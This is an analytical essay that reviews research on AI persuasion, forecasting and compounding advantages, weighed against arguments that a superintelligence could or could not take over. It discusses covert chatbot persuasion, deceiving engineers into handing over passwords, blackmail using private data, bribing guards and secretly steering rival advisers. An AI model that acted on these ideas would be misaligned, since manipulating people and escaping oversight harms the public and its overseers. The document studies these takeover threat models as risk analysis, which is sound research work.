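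### AI against debate champions

AI has had no clear advantage over people in single messages. *LLM-generated messages can persuade humans on policy issues* reports that AI and ordinary people were similarly persuasive, and suggests that experts might still do better than AI. In typed conversations, however, AI now out-persuades even experts. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared leading language models with several groups of human persuaders. The models moved the people they talked to by about 13 points.

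| Human persuaders | Their effect in points | AI's lead in points |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary people | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

All 56 debaters had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They chose the issues, spent about eight hours each on paid preparation and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. For the coaching, 43 of them practised against the AI and saw what it would have written at any point in their earlier conversations. The coaching improved their performance by only about 1 point, which could have been chance.

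The table shows no sign that returns to persuasive ability vanish at the top of the human range. The elite debaters beat ordinary people by 3.6 points, and the AI beat the debaters by 4.6. But the AI's lead came from speed and volume. A debater typically took 95 seconds to write 54 words, while the AI produced 294 words in under a second. When the researchers held the AI to the debaters' speed and length, it did no better than the coached debaters and made about 12 factual claims per conversation instead of 37.

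People's reading speed would limit what a superintelligence could gain by writing even faster. The AI's replies came to about 1,900 words per conversation, or eight minutes of reading at 240 words a minute. The effect grew roughly with the logarithm of the number of claims, and going from 12 claims to 37 added about 4 points. If that pattern held, another 4 points would take about 115 claims, or 25 minutes of reading at the same density. A superintelligence would probably do better by finding stronger arguments than by making more of them. The slowed-down AI only tied with the debaters, which shows that the models of 2026 had not found such arguments, though they may still exist.

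Listeners did not protect themselves by checking the claims. Inaccurate claims were about as persuasive as accurate ones, and people who heard more inaccurate claims were hardly more likely to think their partner had made things up. In this respect, they resembled the judge who believed that 8 selected tests were the only ones.

The AI also beat professionals at raising money. Canvassers from a British firm that had raised over £800,000 for Save the Children tried to persuade people to give the charity some of a £1 bonus. They raised donations by 6.6 pence per person compared with a neutral conversation, while the AI raised them by 21.3 pence, more than three times as much. The ratio is uncertain because the canvassers' effect could plausibly be anywhere from 1.5 to 11.6 pence. Everyone in these experiments typed to strangers, and a canvasser at the door, an experienced salesperson or an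 old friend might do better.

### One conversation or eight weeks of hints

In all these experiments, people had agreed to discuss the subject. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested persuasion on people who had not agreed to such a discussion. They built a general-purpose chatbot, recruited American voters to use it for everyday tasks and, after four weeks, randomly divided 3,160 of them into groups.

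For the next eight weeks, one group's chatbot argued against each user's view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, but only when the topic fitted naturally into the conversation. The other users had an ordinary chatbot, and some of them had one openly persuasive conversation about basic income at the end.

The eight weeks of covert argument shifted support for a $1,500 monthly payment by 1 percentage point, too little to distinguish from zero. The effect on a broader three-question scale was also tiny, though just large enough to detect. The single open conversation shifted support for the payment by 21 points.

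The 21 points are a change in the share of people who supported the payment, so we can't compare them directly with the 13 points in the contest with debaters. On the broader scale, the open conversation moved people by about half a point out of a possible four, or about 12 points on a 100-point scale, which is close to the AI's effect on the debaters' issues. The two experiments therefore give similar estimates of how persuasive AI is once it has a listener's attention.

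The covert chatbot rarely had that attention. It brought up basic income in only 3.4% of its conversations, and 40% of users never saw it mentioned, even though the researchers had added economic news and suggested topics to create more opportunities. Sentences mentioning basic income typically totaled 54 words per conversation, compared with 212 words from the AI in the open conversation.

Lack of exposure explains only part of the difference. Being in the covert group raised a user's chance of hearing the argument by about 51 percentage points, so Velez and colleagues divided the average effect by 0.51 to estimate the effect on those it reached. That estimate was about twice the average effect but still less than a fifth of the open conversation's effect. Users whose earlier chats offered the most openings for the argument heard it more than twice as often as those whose chats offered the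 fewest, but they didn't change their minds any more.

Timing explains some of the rest, because the researchers measured the open conversation's effect immediately, while users might have read a covert argument weeks before its effect was measured. Among users who had an opening for the covert argument in the last 24 hours, its estimated effect was about two-fifths of the open conversation's. This comparison is less reliable because these users may have differed from the others.

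A smaller test on the same platform helps to separate the effect of hiding a bias from the effect of how much attention users give the subject. The researchers told the chatbot to present social media favourably, without telling users, and paid the users to discuss the topic with it. This moved opinion almost half as much as the open conversation about basic income did, and most of the effect remained three weeks later. Hidden bias can therefore work well when people spend time on the subject.

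A covert persuader could bring up its subject more often, but people might notice. Users found even the restrained chatbot slightly more biased than the ordinary one and were less willing to keep using it. A superintelligence might win more attention, for instance as a companion that people chose to talk to every day. The experiment did not test that, because the researchers deliberately gave the chatbot mild instructions and users had used it for only a month before the persuasion began.

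### How much does personal data add?

The best evidence that personal data helps an AI persuade comes from Salvi and colleagues' debates. When GPT-4 knew six facts about its opponent, including age, education and political party, the opponent's odds of moving towards its side were 81% higher than with a human debater (plausible range 26% to 161%). Without the facts, GPT-4 had no clear advantage over humans. Human debaters who received the same facts did no better than those who did not.

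Other experiments found much smaller benefits from tailoring. *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models* (Hackenburg and Margetts, 2024) found no significant difference in persuasiveness between GPT-4's tailored messages and its general ones. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) also found no clear advantage. In the much larger study of conversations, tailoring added only 0.4 points.

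Part of the disagreement may be chance, since Salvi and colleagues held only 150 debates in each of their four versions. The format may matter too. They told GPT-4 to write just one or two sentences at each stage, and choosing the right argument is more important when there is room for only one. In a longer conversation, an AI can try many arguments and learn from the listener's replies which work, so it needs less information in advance. No experiment has tested this explanation directly.

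Wrong information about the recipient can make an appeal less persuasive. *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale (2026)* reports two studies of donation appeals. Appeals tailored to the recipient raised more money than general ones in only one study, but appeals tailored to the wrong kind of person did worse in both.

All this evidence concerns fairly ordinary data, such as age, politics and survey answers, which also predicted individuals poorly. A superintelligence that had read someone's private messages might learn of a secret debt or an affair. Knowing that could be far more useful than knowing their age, but mainly for bribery or blackmail, which these experiments did not cover.

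### From changing opinions to controlling behaviour

AI can also persuade people to act, at least when the action is easy. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) tested whether conversations with language models could persuade people in Britain to sign real petitions with their names and email addresses. The conversations raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in one experiment and 19.7 in another.

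The methods that changed opinions most did not produce the most signatures. Giving people facts about the issue was among the best ways to change opinions but the worst way to get signatures, raising the signing rate by 16.2 points compared with 23.7 for a mixture of methods. The extra signatures came mainly from people who already supported the cause, while opinions changed mainly among people who did not. We therefore can't use an AI's effect on opinions to predict how well it could make people act against their own views.

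People also gave up almost nothing by taking the actions in these experiments. Nobody has tested whether a chatbot can get an official to break the law, or an engineer to hand over a password when doing so could end their career. The example of the cautious judge suggests that such people would be harder to persuade with honest evidence. Deception might still work if it made the action seem safe, because the engineer would then not know the stakes were high.

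**Persistence.** The effects of a single conversation mostly fade. In the contest with debaters, researchers questioned the listeners again 5 to 10 months later. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 points to 0.4, too little to detect. Neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new decision about donating after four and a half months. Fading doesn't matter to a persuader that only needs a signature or a password today, but one that needs lasting loyalty has to keep returning. The effect of the eight weeks of covert argument showed no clear sign of building up over time.

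A short warning can remove about half of an AI's persuasive effect. Orchinik and Rand (2026), in *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, told some of their 3,208 American participants that language models can have motives beyond accuracy and may present information selectively. Without the warning, people moved about 8 points towards the AI's position, and the warning cut this by 48%. Telling people which side the AI would take made no significant difference. Warnings may work less well against other methods. Carrella, Simchon and colleagues (2025), in *Warning people that they are being microtargeted fails to eliminate persuasive advantage*, found that political advertisements tailored to people's personalities kept a persuasive advantage despite pop-up warnings.

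**Rival persuaders.** In most of these experiments, the listener heard only one side. If a defence lawyer in the prosecutor example can order a test that always reveals the truth, convictions fall from 60 to 30, however clever the prosecutor is. The defence lawyer only needs evidence that the judge can check. Many political questions have no such test, so the more persuasive side could keep an advantage there. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that if both sides use AI, power could pass to the companies that decide which positions their models will argue for. A superintelligence that secretly controlled both sides' advisers would have no real rival.

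A small average effect can matter if an AI talks with very many people. In a country with 100 million voters, a shift of 1 percentage point would be a million votes, enough to decide a close election. But covert persuasion on that scale leaves evidence in millions of conversations, and outsiders could look for it by regularly asking the chatbot the same questions.

### The dog and its bone

In *AI will change the world, but won't take it over*, Barak and Edelman doubt that greater intelligence helps much in manipulating people. They write that anyone who has tried to persuade a dog to give up a bone, or a child to give up a toy, knows "the diminishing returns that an intelligence advantage has in such a situation".

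The comparison with a philosopher trying to persuade a dog is weaker than it looks. The philosopher has no advantage over anyone else because a dog can't follow an argument, whereas people can. The experiments show that an AI can use arguments to outperform the best human persuaders. Of the listeners who initially opposed a position, 48% supported it after talking with the AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking with human persuaders, depending on the group.

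Barak and Edelman could fairly reply that the AI was only as persuasive as the debaters when it had to write at their speed, and that few people care strongly about their opinion on a housing policy. The experiments don't show how much a superintelligence could gain by argument alone from someone with a great deal to lose.

But a dog owner can get the bone without relying on argument, by offering a piece of chicken in exchange or by training the dog for months beforehand to drop things on command. Both methods depend on understanding dogs and planning ahead, and both often work. A superintelligence could likewise offer people money, medicine or companionship, and could start long before it needed anything from them. People do have a defence that dogs lack, because they can ask someone else about an offer before accepting it.

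## Do unpredictable events limit what better planning can achieve?

A plan that takes years to work can fail because of an election, an illness or an accident that nobody foresaw. Barak and Edelman based their 2022 case against an AI takeover mainly on this point. They accept that AI may outperform all humans in many fields, but they argue that its advantage shrinks as plans get longer. An AI would therefore outperform human engineers by much more than it would outperform human chief executives.

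### The engineer and the chief executive

In Barak and Edelman's terms, an engineer's work is short-term even if it takes months, because other people can judge the finished bridge or program on its own merits. A chief executive's strategy is long-term because nobody can judge it with confidence until the company has carried it out.

Barak and Edelman argue that a sophisticated forecasting method can beat a simple rule by a wide margin in the near future, but that uncertainty grows further ahead until even the best method does no better than the rule. For example, a weather model predicts tomorrow's temperature much better than the seasonal average does, but for a day next month the average is about as good. They expect the same in business and politics, where results depend on large numbers of people who are hard to predict. They also assume that elaborate long-term strategies depend on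 such forecasts, and that AI's main advantage over people is processing large amounts of information quickly. If all this is true, that advantage is of little use to a superintelligence planning far ahead.

They also argue that an AI trained by trial and error has to succeed sometimes to learn what works. If each step has a 1% chance of leading to a dead end, a 1,000-step plan succeeds only about once in 23,000 attempts. A chief executive also can't rerun a merger the way a chess program can return to a position and try something else.

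The line between the two kinds of work is less clear than the example suggests. One reader of the essay objected that scientists follow long-term programmes too. The mathematician Richard Hamilton outlined a way to prove the Poincaré conjecture, a famous problem about three-dimensional shapes. It was not at all obvious that his approach would work until Grigori Perelman used it to prove the conjecture.

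### How much time does precision buy?

Scientists call a system chaotic if small uncertainties about it grow exponentially. Suppose a forecast starts with an error of size *e*, the error doubles every two days, and the forecast becomes useless when the error reaches size *L*. The forecast then lasts for

*T* = 2 × log₂(*L*/*e*) days.

Measuring a thousand times more precisely divides *e* by 1,000 and adds 2 × log₂(1,000), or about 20 days. Another thousandfold improvement adds only another 20. Returns diminish in the same way with the Held–Karp method for the travelling salesman problem, where a thousand times more computation adds about ten cities.

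Heninger and Johnson (2023), in *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*, argue that chaos limits some abilities of even an arbitrarily intelligent system. They report that after about ten days, historical averages for a place predict its weather better than simulations do. Forecasts for the next few days have improved steadily over the decades, which they guess is because computing power has grown exponentially while the problem has become exponentially harder. In the real atmosphere, very small errors also grow faster than large ones, so extra precision extends forecasts by even less than this exponential relationship implies.

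Pinball shows how soon prediction can fail. According to AI Impacts' *You Can't Predict a Game of Pinball*, uncertainty about the ball's position grows about fivefold each time it hits one of the discs on the table. After 12 bounces, an uncertainty the size of an atom grows as large as the discs. Launching the ball a thousand times more precisely would let a player predict only about four more bounces. Greater intelligence doesn't remove this limit, because the missing information is about where the ball started.

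### Which human affairs behave like the weather?

Some systems amplify small differences, as the weather does. In a very close election, a few hundred votes can decide who governs for years. Bank runs and the early days of an epidemic also amplify small differences. Other systems damp them. If a baker charges slightly too much for a loaf, customers go elsewhere and the baker lowers the price, so the mistake has no effect a year later.

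Averages over many people are often predictable even when individuals are not. An insurer can't tell which of its customers will die next year but can estimate how many. Heninger and Johnson make a similar point about simple chaotic systems, whose statistics can be predicted much further ahead than their exact paths. They warn that in more complicated systems the statistics can also change unpredictably, as death rates do when a pandemic begins.

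People's own decisions may be partly chaotic. Heninger and Johnson write that single neurons and small networks of neurons sometimes behave chaotically. Nobody knows whether the brain as a whole amplifies small uncertainties in its neurons into different decisions. Heninger and Johnson think it likely that some important aspects of human behaviour are unpredictable in principle, which would make it harder for a superintelligence to control a particular person precisely for a long time. This unpredictability would matter much less for a plan that can succeed through any one of many people, such as offering a bribe to a million guards.

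### AI forecasters against the best humans

Superforecasters are people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments. The Forecasting Research Institute compares them with AI systems on ForecastBench, a test of real-world questions. Forecasts are graded by Brier score, the average squared difference between the probability given and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25.

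In October 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* gave the best AI model an error score of 0.101 and the superforecasters 0.081. Those are roughly the scores they would get if the model missed by 32 percentage points on every forecast and the superforecasters by 28. By July 2026, several AI systems were statistically level with the superforecasters, according to the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. One system, from the company Cassi AI, ranked above them on prediction-platform questions, which often need judgement about one-off events.

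The superforecasters last made predictions for the test in 2024, so the institute has to estimate how well they would have done on later questions. Good Judgment rejects the claim of parity for this reason in *Not So Fast*, but the company sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has a financial interest in the matter.

Tournaments on the forecasting platform Metaculus avoid this problem, because professional forecasters and AI bots answer the same questions in the same season. The table shows how a team of the ten best bots did against a team of ten professionals. A score of zero would mean the teams did equally well.

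| Season | Bot team's score |
|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.3 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.3 |

The last two differences are small enough to be due to chance. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports this for the summer difference. The best individuals were still human. Nine of the ten professionals beat every bot in the spring, and four did in the summer.

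These results show that AI has matched or nearly matched the best human forecasters, but not that it has far surpassed them. On some questions, there may be little room left to improve. Dominus (2026) calculates in *The Copier Line*, a pseudonymous analysis of ForecastBench, that no human or machine forecaster on the test has reliably beaten the market prices supplied with the questions. Market prices already combine many people's knowledge, so a forecaster needs new information or a better interpretation to improve on them.

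How well a model forecasts seems to depend heavily on its access to information. *Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (Li, Li and Cong, 2026) tested six models on questions from the prediction market Polymarket, without letting them search for news. On events after the models' training, four versions of Claude scored between 0.183 and 0.192, where lower is better. Always forecasting the overall share of "yes" outcomes would have scored about 0.216. The newer versions did no better than the older ones, and Opus 4.6 did slightly worse than Opus 4.1. The researchers suggest that internet access would probably have improved the scores and might have changed how the versions compared.

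### Does the advantage fade with distance?

The tournaments provide little evidence about long-term plans, because their questions concern the next few weeks or months. For example, every scored question in the spring Metaculus tournament was due to resolve by the end of May.

In *ForecastBench-Sim*, Lee, Merrill and Karger (2026) avoided the wait by asking AI models about matches of Freeciv, a computer strategy game in which simulated civilisations found cities, trade and fight. They gave the models a report on the game at turn 60 and asked what would happen 30 to 210 turns later. The average error on quantities such as the number of cities rose almost fivefold from the nearest horizon to the furthest. On yes-or-no questions, the average Brier score, where lower is better, rose from 0.205 to 0.264, which is worse than the 0.25 the models would have scored by answering 50% every time.

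These figures fit the first part of Barak and Edelman's argument, that errors grow with distance. Testing the second part, that better forecasters lose their advantage, requires comparing stronger and weaker models. In *Is Capability a Liability?*, Merrill, Lee and Karger (2026) compared 28 models. The table shows the correlation between a model's general ability and the accuracy of its numerical forecasts. A positive number means that more capable models tended to forecast better.

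| Forecasts | Nearest horizon | Furthest horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Freeciv | +0.67 after 30 turns | −0.42 after 210 turns |
| US measles cases, 1928–1962 | +0.64 after 2 weeks | −0.41 after 20 weeks |

The more capable models lost their advantage and also made large errors. They extrapolated rapid growth and raised their highest estimates accordingly, so those estimates were far too high when growth stopped. For example, when Claude Opus 4.6 forecast Brazilian prices from the late 1980s, it noted that a currency reform could end the hyperinflation but followed the trend anyway, and its central forecasts were about seven million times too high.

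This looks like a correctable mistake. A forecaster who cannot tell when growth will stop can always give a wider range, so a better reasoner need not do worse than a simple rule. The chess engine Leela had a similar flaw in queen-odds games, where more search made it play worse until its developers changed its assumption about the opponent.

The decline also depends on the kind of question. When a series grew in a straight line before crashing, the more capable models still forecast better at the longest horizon. They also did better on yes-or-no questions about the Freeciv games, where a single wild overestimate affects the score much less. So a more capable model might be better at predicting whether a company will be larger in five years, but worse at predicting how much larger. The correlations show which models did better, but not by how much.

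In real prediction markets, by contrast, models were at the greatest disadvantage at the shortest horizon. *LLM-as-a-Prophet* tested models at different times before an event's outcome was known. It found that some models beat the market at longer lead times, but that the market was more accurate close to the event. Traders reacted to breaking news faster than the models did, and at that point fresh information mattered more than analysis.

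Individual lives are hard to predict even with years of data. In the Fragile Families Challenge (Salganik et al., 2020), 160 teams used thousands of facts about each family from a child's first nine years to predict six outcomes at age 15, for about 4,000 American children and their families. The best models explained only about a fifth of the variation in school grades and material hardship, and about a twentieth in the other four outcomes, such as eviction. A simple model that used four facts did only slightly worse.

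The organisers could not tell from these scores alone how much of the rest was due to chance and how much to facts missing from the data. Either way, cleverer analysis of the same data helped little.

### Planning without prediction

Barak and Edelman's argument is strongest against elaborate plans that depend on a precise chain of future events, but a good planner may not need such plans. In the LessWrong discussion of *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*, one commenter wrote that a well-behaved superintelligence asked to solve a problem would come up with plans that do not rely on predicting unpredictable things.

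One way to do this is to correct course. Nobody can predict which way a riderless bicycle will fall, but a rider can keep it upright with small adjustments. Suppose again that errors double every two days. To predict the result 20 days ahead, a planner's initial error must be about a thousand times smaller than the error it can tolerate at the end. If it can act every two days, it only has to halve the error each time. This favours a planner that notices and responds to problems quickly, so a machine that thinks faster than people would have an advantage that chaos doesn't remove. But the planner also needs enough control over events to make the corrections, and its opponents will be correcting course too.

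Another way is to choose a plan that works in many futures. Suppose there are ten equally likely futures. A bold plan earns £10 million in the first and nothing in the others, while a robust plan earns £3 million in each of the first eight. The bold plan earns £1 million on average and the robust plan £2.4 million. A planner with perfect foresight would choose the bold plan in the first future and the robust plan in the next seven, for an average of £3.1 million. In this example, a planner that knows only the bold plan gains £1.4 million on average by discovering the robust one, twice the £0.7 million that perfect foresight would then add.

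A planner can also control what it can't predict, or stay away from it. A commenter on *You Can’t Predict a Game of Pinball* wrote that "an ounce of prevention is worth far more than a pound of cure". A company can buy a generator without knowing when the power will fail, and a lobbyist can befriend both candidates without knowing who will win. *Chaos Alone Is No Bar to Superintelligence* accepts that chaos limits what a superintelligence could do, but denies that this would stop it from outsmarting humanity and taking over.

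The best answer to these replies is that people can think of generators and friendly candidates without a superintelligence. If the plans that survive surprises are usually simple, people can find them too. But a simple plan can contain very difficult steps. "Invent a valuable drug, sell it and buy more computers" is easy to think of and hard to carry out. Barak and Edelman expect AI to surpass people at scientific and technical work, so an AI could follow an ordinary long-term strategy and still gain a great deal at each step. They answer that humans would have AI tools for the same steps, which makes access to those tools as important as the length of the plan.

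One reader of their essay argued that an AI would need only one long plan with a significant advantage over humans, so showing that most such plans fail is not enough. This is a fair objection to any claim that a takeover is impossible. But an AI with only one attempt has to recognise the successful plan beforehand, and unpredictable events make that harder.

### Fewer mistakes, longer plans

Reliability is also valuable in long plans, such as the hypothetical 100-task plan that a single failure ruins. If each step succeeds with probability *p*, a plan of *n* steps succeeds with probability *p*ⁿ. The longest plan with at least a 90% chance of success has ln(0.9)/ln(*p*) steps, rounded down. The table shows this length for planners that make fewer and fewer mistakes. In the last column, accidents that no planner could foresee also ruin 1% of the steps.

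| Planner's mistakes | Longest plan without accidents | Longest plan with accidents |
|---|---|---|
| 1% of steps | 10 steps | 5 steps |
| 0.1% of steps | 105 steps | 9 steps |
| 0.01% of steps | 1,053 steps | 10 steps |

Without accidents, a planner that makes a tenth as many mistakes can complete a plan ten times as long. This is a far better return than the logarithmic return on precision in a chaotic system. But when accidents can happen, even a planner that never made a mistake could complete only ten steps with the same confidence. How much a superintelligence would gain from greater reliability therefore depends on whether long plans usually fail because of the planner's mistakes or because of outside events. Mistakes probably matter more in a software project, while outside events, including the enemy's decisions, may matter more in a war.

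The table assumes that all steps are equally hard, that they fail independently, and that nobody can repair a failure. The last assumption matters most, as it did for the 100-task plan. Without accidents, a planner that makes mistakes in 1% of steps can complete 10 steps, or 1,053 if it can retry each failed step once. One independent retry per step therefore helps as much as making a hundred times fewer mistakes. Companies and governments can often retry failed steps, which helps explain how fallible people complete long projects.

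Failures that share a cause change the result too. If a plan can fail only because the planner has completely misunderstood its opponent, and the chance of that is 1%, then a plan of any length succeeds 99% of the time. Adding steps doesn't lower the chance of success, and the planner gains most by checking its understanding before it begins.

### How has the 2022 claim held up?

Barak and Edelman's prediction about engineers looks accurate in 2026. AI has refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis and helped to factor an 896-bit number, and anyone with the right knowledge can check both results. Barak and Edelman's definition makes this short-term work, even though a long proof may contain thousands of steps. An election or a storm doesn't make a proof less certain, so the number of steps in a task is a poor guide to how unpredictable it is.

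Their premise about training has held up less well. In 2022 they could write that reinforcement learning (training by trial and error with rewards) had achieved little outside games and other simple settings. Developers have since used it to train models to reason through long problems and to act as agents. It works best where a computer can check the result quickly, as with a proof or a program, so its success so far does not show that an AI can learn to run a company this way.

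Technical skill and judgement about human affairs also look less separate than they did. In *Tetlock Among the Machines*, de Neufville (2026), who works with an AI forecasting company, considered language models close to the best human forecasters on social and political questions by August 2026, having thought a year earlier that they could not compete. This was partly because models that solve important open problems in mathematics can evidently produce new insights. At that time, AI agents held five of the top ten places in a Metaculus competition, including first.

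The prediction about chief executives remains untested. Today's models are too new for anyone to have watched one run a company for several years, and forecasts about the next few months are weak evidence about strategy for the next decade. Chaos is a good reason to expect that a superintelligence could not foresee the distant future in detail, but a much weaker reason to expect that people could match its strategies, since a strategy can succeed through quick corrections and well-executed steps. A fair test would have AI and human managers run similar businesses through the same shocks for several years, with equally good technical tools.

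## Can limited advantages add up to lasting power?

A superintelligence that cannot foresee the distant future may still make slightly better decisions than its rivals, thousands of times over. According to the argument from hard problems to weak machines, this would not matter much, because slightly better solutions bring only slightly greater rewards (premise 4), and those rewards have only small long-term consequences (premise 5). Branwen rejects both premises in *Complexity no Bar to AI*.

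### Thin margins and compound growth

Against premise 4, Branwen argues that competition can turn a small difference in performance into a large difference in reward. A sprinter who finishes a hundredth of a second ahead wins the race. Shipping companies keep only a few per cent of their revenue as profit, so a small saving can raise their profit sharply. If a company with annual revenue of £100 million and costs of £97 million cuts those costs by 1% through better planning, its profit rises from £3 million to £3.97 million, an increase of 32%. But once its rivals find the same savings, competition passes most of the gain to customers.

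Branwen argues against premise 5 by appealing to compound growth. An investor who earns 8% a year instead of 7% has 59% more after 50 years and about two and a half times as much after 100. Advantages also multiply when success requires several things at once. If a scientist's output is proportional to the product of five abilities, a scientist who is 10% better at each produces 61% more.

Growth of this kind slows when there is little left to gain. For example, an investor who has bought most of the stock market can't go on beating it.

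### Winning 51 bets in 100

Suppose a player has a 51% chance of winning each of a long series of £1 bets.

| Bets | Average lead | Typical swing from luck | Chance of being ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | £2 | £10 | 54% |
| 1,000 | £20 | £32 | 73% |
| 10,000 | £200 | £100 | 98% |

The average lead grows in proportion to the number of bets, but the swing from luck grows only with the square root of that number, so skill eventually outweighs luck. This happens much sooner with a larger advantage. A player who wins 52% of the time needs only 2,500 bets to have the same 98% chance of being ahead, and one who wins 55% needs only 400. Komodo is nearly certain to beat Carlsen in a five-game match for the same reason, because its advantage in each game is far larger.

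These figures assume that the bets are independent. Suppose instead that the 1,000 bets come in ten batches of 100, and that all the bets in a batch win or lose together because they depend on one event, such as an election. The player is then effectively making ten large bets and has only a 40% chance of finishing ahead.

The player also has to survive the bad runs. Suppose an AI starts with £10 and its human opponents with £100, and they bet £1 at a time until one side has everything. If the AI wins each bet with probability *p*, and *r* stands for (1 − *p*)/*p*, its chance of ending up with all the money is

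(1 − *r*¹⁰) / (1 − *r*¹¹⁰).

| AI's chance of winning each bet | AI's chance of taking everything |
|---|---|
| 50% (in the limit) | 9% |
| 51% | 33% |
| 55% | 87% |
| 60% | 98% |
| 70% | over 99.9% |

If the AI has a 51% chance of winning each round, it will probably go broke because it starts with so little. At 60%, the humans' extra money hardly protects them, and raising the AI's chance to 70% adds only about two percentage points to its chance of winning overall.

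The humans could do much better by raising the stakes. If each bet were £10 instead of £1, an AI that won 60% of the bets would take everything only 34% of the time. A side with more resources and less skill should therefore prefer a few large contests to many small ones.

Small advantages also add up only if the AI's opponents keep playing. They may not realise that they are outmatched, since the test that took about 400 rounds to detect a bias towards rock would take nearly 20,000 to tell a 51% player from a 50% one. By then they would have lost £400 on average. But people can stop without statistical proof, just because they are losing money, and governments often form alliances against a country just because it is getting stronger.

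### Are the people in charge especially clever?

Barak and Edelman, like Chollet, argue that the cleverest people are not the ones in charge. As evidence, they cite Swedish army test scores from *Who Becomes a Politician?* (Dal Bó, Finan and colleagues, 2017), which matched the results of men born between 1951 and 1980 to their later occupations. At 18 or 19, the men took a cognitive test that covered reasoning with words, numbers and shapes. Psychologists interviewed those with average or better results and gave them a leadership score. Both scales run from 1 to 9, centred on 5, and each point is half a standard deviation.

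| Occupation | Cognitive score | Leadership score | Yearly earnings (thousand kronor) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chief executives, 10–24 employees | 5.8 | 6.1 | 676 |
| Chief executives, 25–249 employees | 6.2 | 6.4 | 1,046 |
| Chief executives, 250 or more employees | 6.7 | 6.8 | 1,926 |
| Members of parliament | 6.4 | 6.6 | 802 |
| Doctors | 7.4 | 6.5 | 640 |
| Academic economists | 7.0 | 5.9 | 530 |

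The average chief executive of a large company scored higher than about four in five men. Barak and Edelman argue that if processing information quickly were the key to leadership, chief executives would come from the top 0.1%. They doubt that companies are choosing badly, because companies pay chief executives so much that they have a strong reason to look for better ones.

Comparing occupations is a poor way to measure what intelligence adds to performance within an occupation. Medical schools select largely by grades. Companies choosing chief executives also want experience, ambition and skill with people, and many clever people would rather be doctors. Among chief executives, cognitive scores rise with the size of the company. Adams, Keloharju and Knüpfer (2018), in *Are CEOs born leaders?*, also used Swedish data and combined cognitive ability with other psychological traits and height.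 The median head of a large company was in the top 5% on this combined measure, and pay rose with the traits in nearly a straight line.

The correlations were fairly low, though. According to Science Norway's *The people who become CEOs aren't necessarily the smartest in the company*, a large company often has more than a hundred people who score higher than its top manager on the qualities we associate with managers.

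The heads of large companies can have a modest average cognitive score even if the returns to intelligence are large. As a rough calculation, suppose that they are the top 0.1% of men on some overall measure of suitability, and that suitability and test scores follow bell curves. Their average score then implies a correlation of only about 0.25 between test scores and suitability. Yet a man whose test score is three standard deviations above the mean would be about 11 times as likely to run a large company as a man with an average score. Each extra standard deviation would slightly more than double his chances, with little sign of levelling off.

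Studies disagree about how cognitive ability relates to pay among top earners. *The plateauing of cognitive ability among top earners* (Keuschnigg, van de Rijt and Bol, 2023) examined 59,000 Swedish men. Average ability rose with pay up to about €60,000 a year, then stayed level at one standard deviation above the mean, according to results quoted by Marginal Revolution (2023). The top 1% of earners scored slightly worse than the men just below them. The researchers think luck and family background probably explain much of this, according to the University of Amsterdam (2023).

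*On the Shape of the Ability-Earnings Relation* (Terviö 2023) found no such plateau in records of 336,000 Finnish men. Men at the 80th percentile of earnings were on average at the 60th percentile of cognitive ability, those at the 90th were at the 68th, and those in the top 1% were at the 80th, so ability rose faster towards the top. Bratsberg, Rogeberg and Terviö later found the same pattern among more than 350,000 men in each of Finland and Norway, as Cowen (2024) reports in *IQ matters more at the very top*. Nobody has explained why the plateau appears in Sweden but not in these two countries.

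Even the Swedish plateau would not prove that extra ability stops raising income. It concerns the average ability of men with a given income, not the average income of men with a given ability. Suppose ability determines who becomes a banker and luck determines which bankers get rich. The richest bankers will then be no cleverer than the others, though a cleverer person still has a better chance of becoming a rich banker. Terviö also found that the average income of Finnish men rose with ability across the whole range, most steeply near the top.

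None of this research covers anyone far outside the human range. The Swedish army gave its top score of 9 to the best 4% of men, so the scale can't distinguish a clever man from a genius. Like Yudkowsky, Branwen argues that human abilities vary little in absolute terms. People can typically repeat between three and seven digits backwards, while a cheap computer can reverse a list of millions. If differences among people help decide who becomes rich or does important research, a much larger difference might matter far more. But luck and contacts might limit a superintelligence too, and we can't learn how much from the data on human leaders.

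### Does power come from intelligence or from other people?

In *The mistake of conflating intelligence and power*, the podcaster Patel (2026) argues that powerful people owe their position mainly to authority and trust, which get many others to work with them. Patel says that physicists don't run the world, and that Donald Trump is powerful because hundreds of millions of people accept the legitimacy of a US government that gives its president a great deal of authority. Patel thinks games such as Go mislead us about power because people designed them to reward strategic reasoning on its own.

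Patel thinks intelligence matters more for groups than for individuals. Richard Trevithick, who invented the high-pressure steam engine, died in poverty, but having many people like him helped Britain build an empire. An AI trained to write excellent code might be no better at gaining power than Trevithick was. Patel therefore expects automated companies to outcompete everyone else in ordinary commercial ways, and doubts that a single AI will outthink everyone.

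One reader of Patel's essay replied that intelligence can strongly influence power without being the only influence, and asked whether someone with an IQ of 70 could become president. The same reader argued that an AI is already a group, because it can copy itself and share memories. Another reader pointed out that human groups have to combine the talents of different people, whereas a single AI might understand physics as well as a great physicist does and people as well as a successful politician does.

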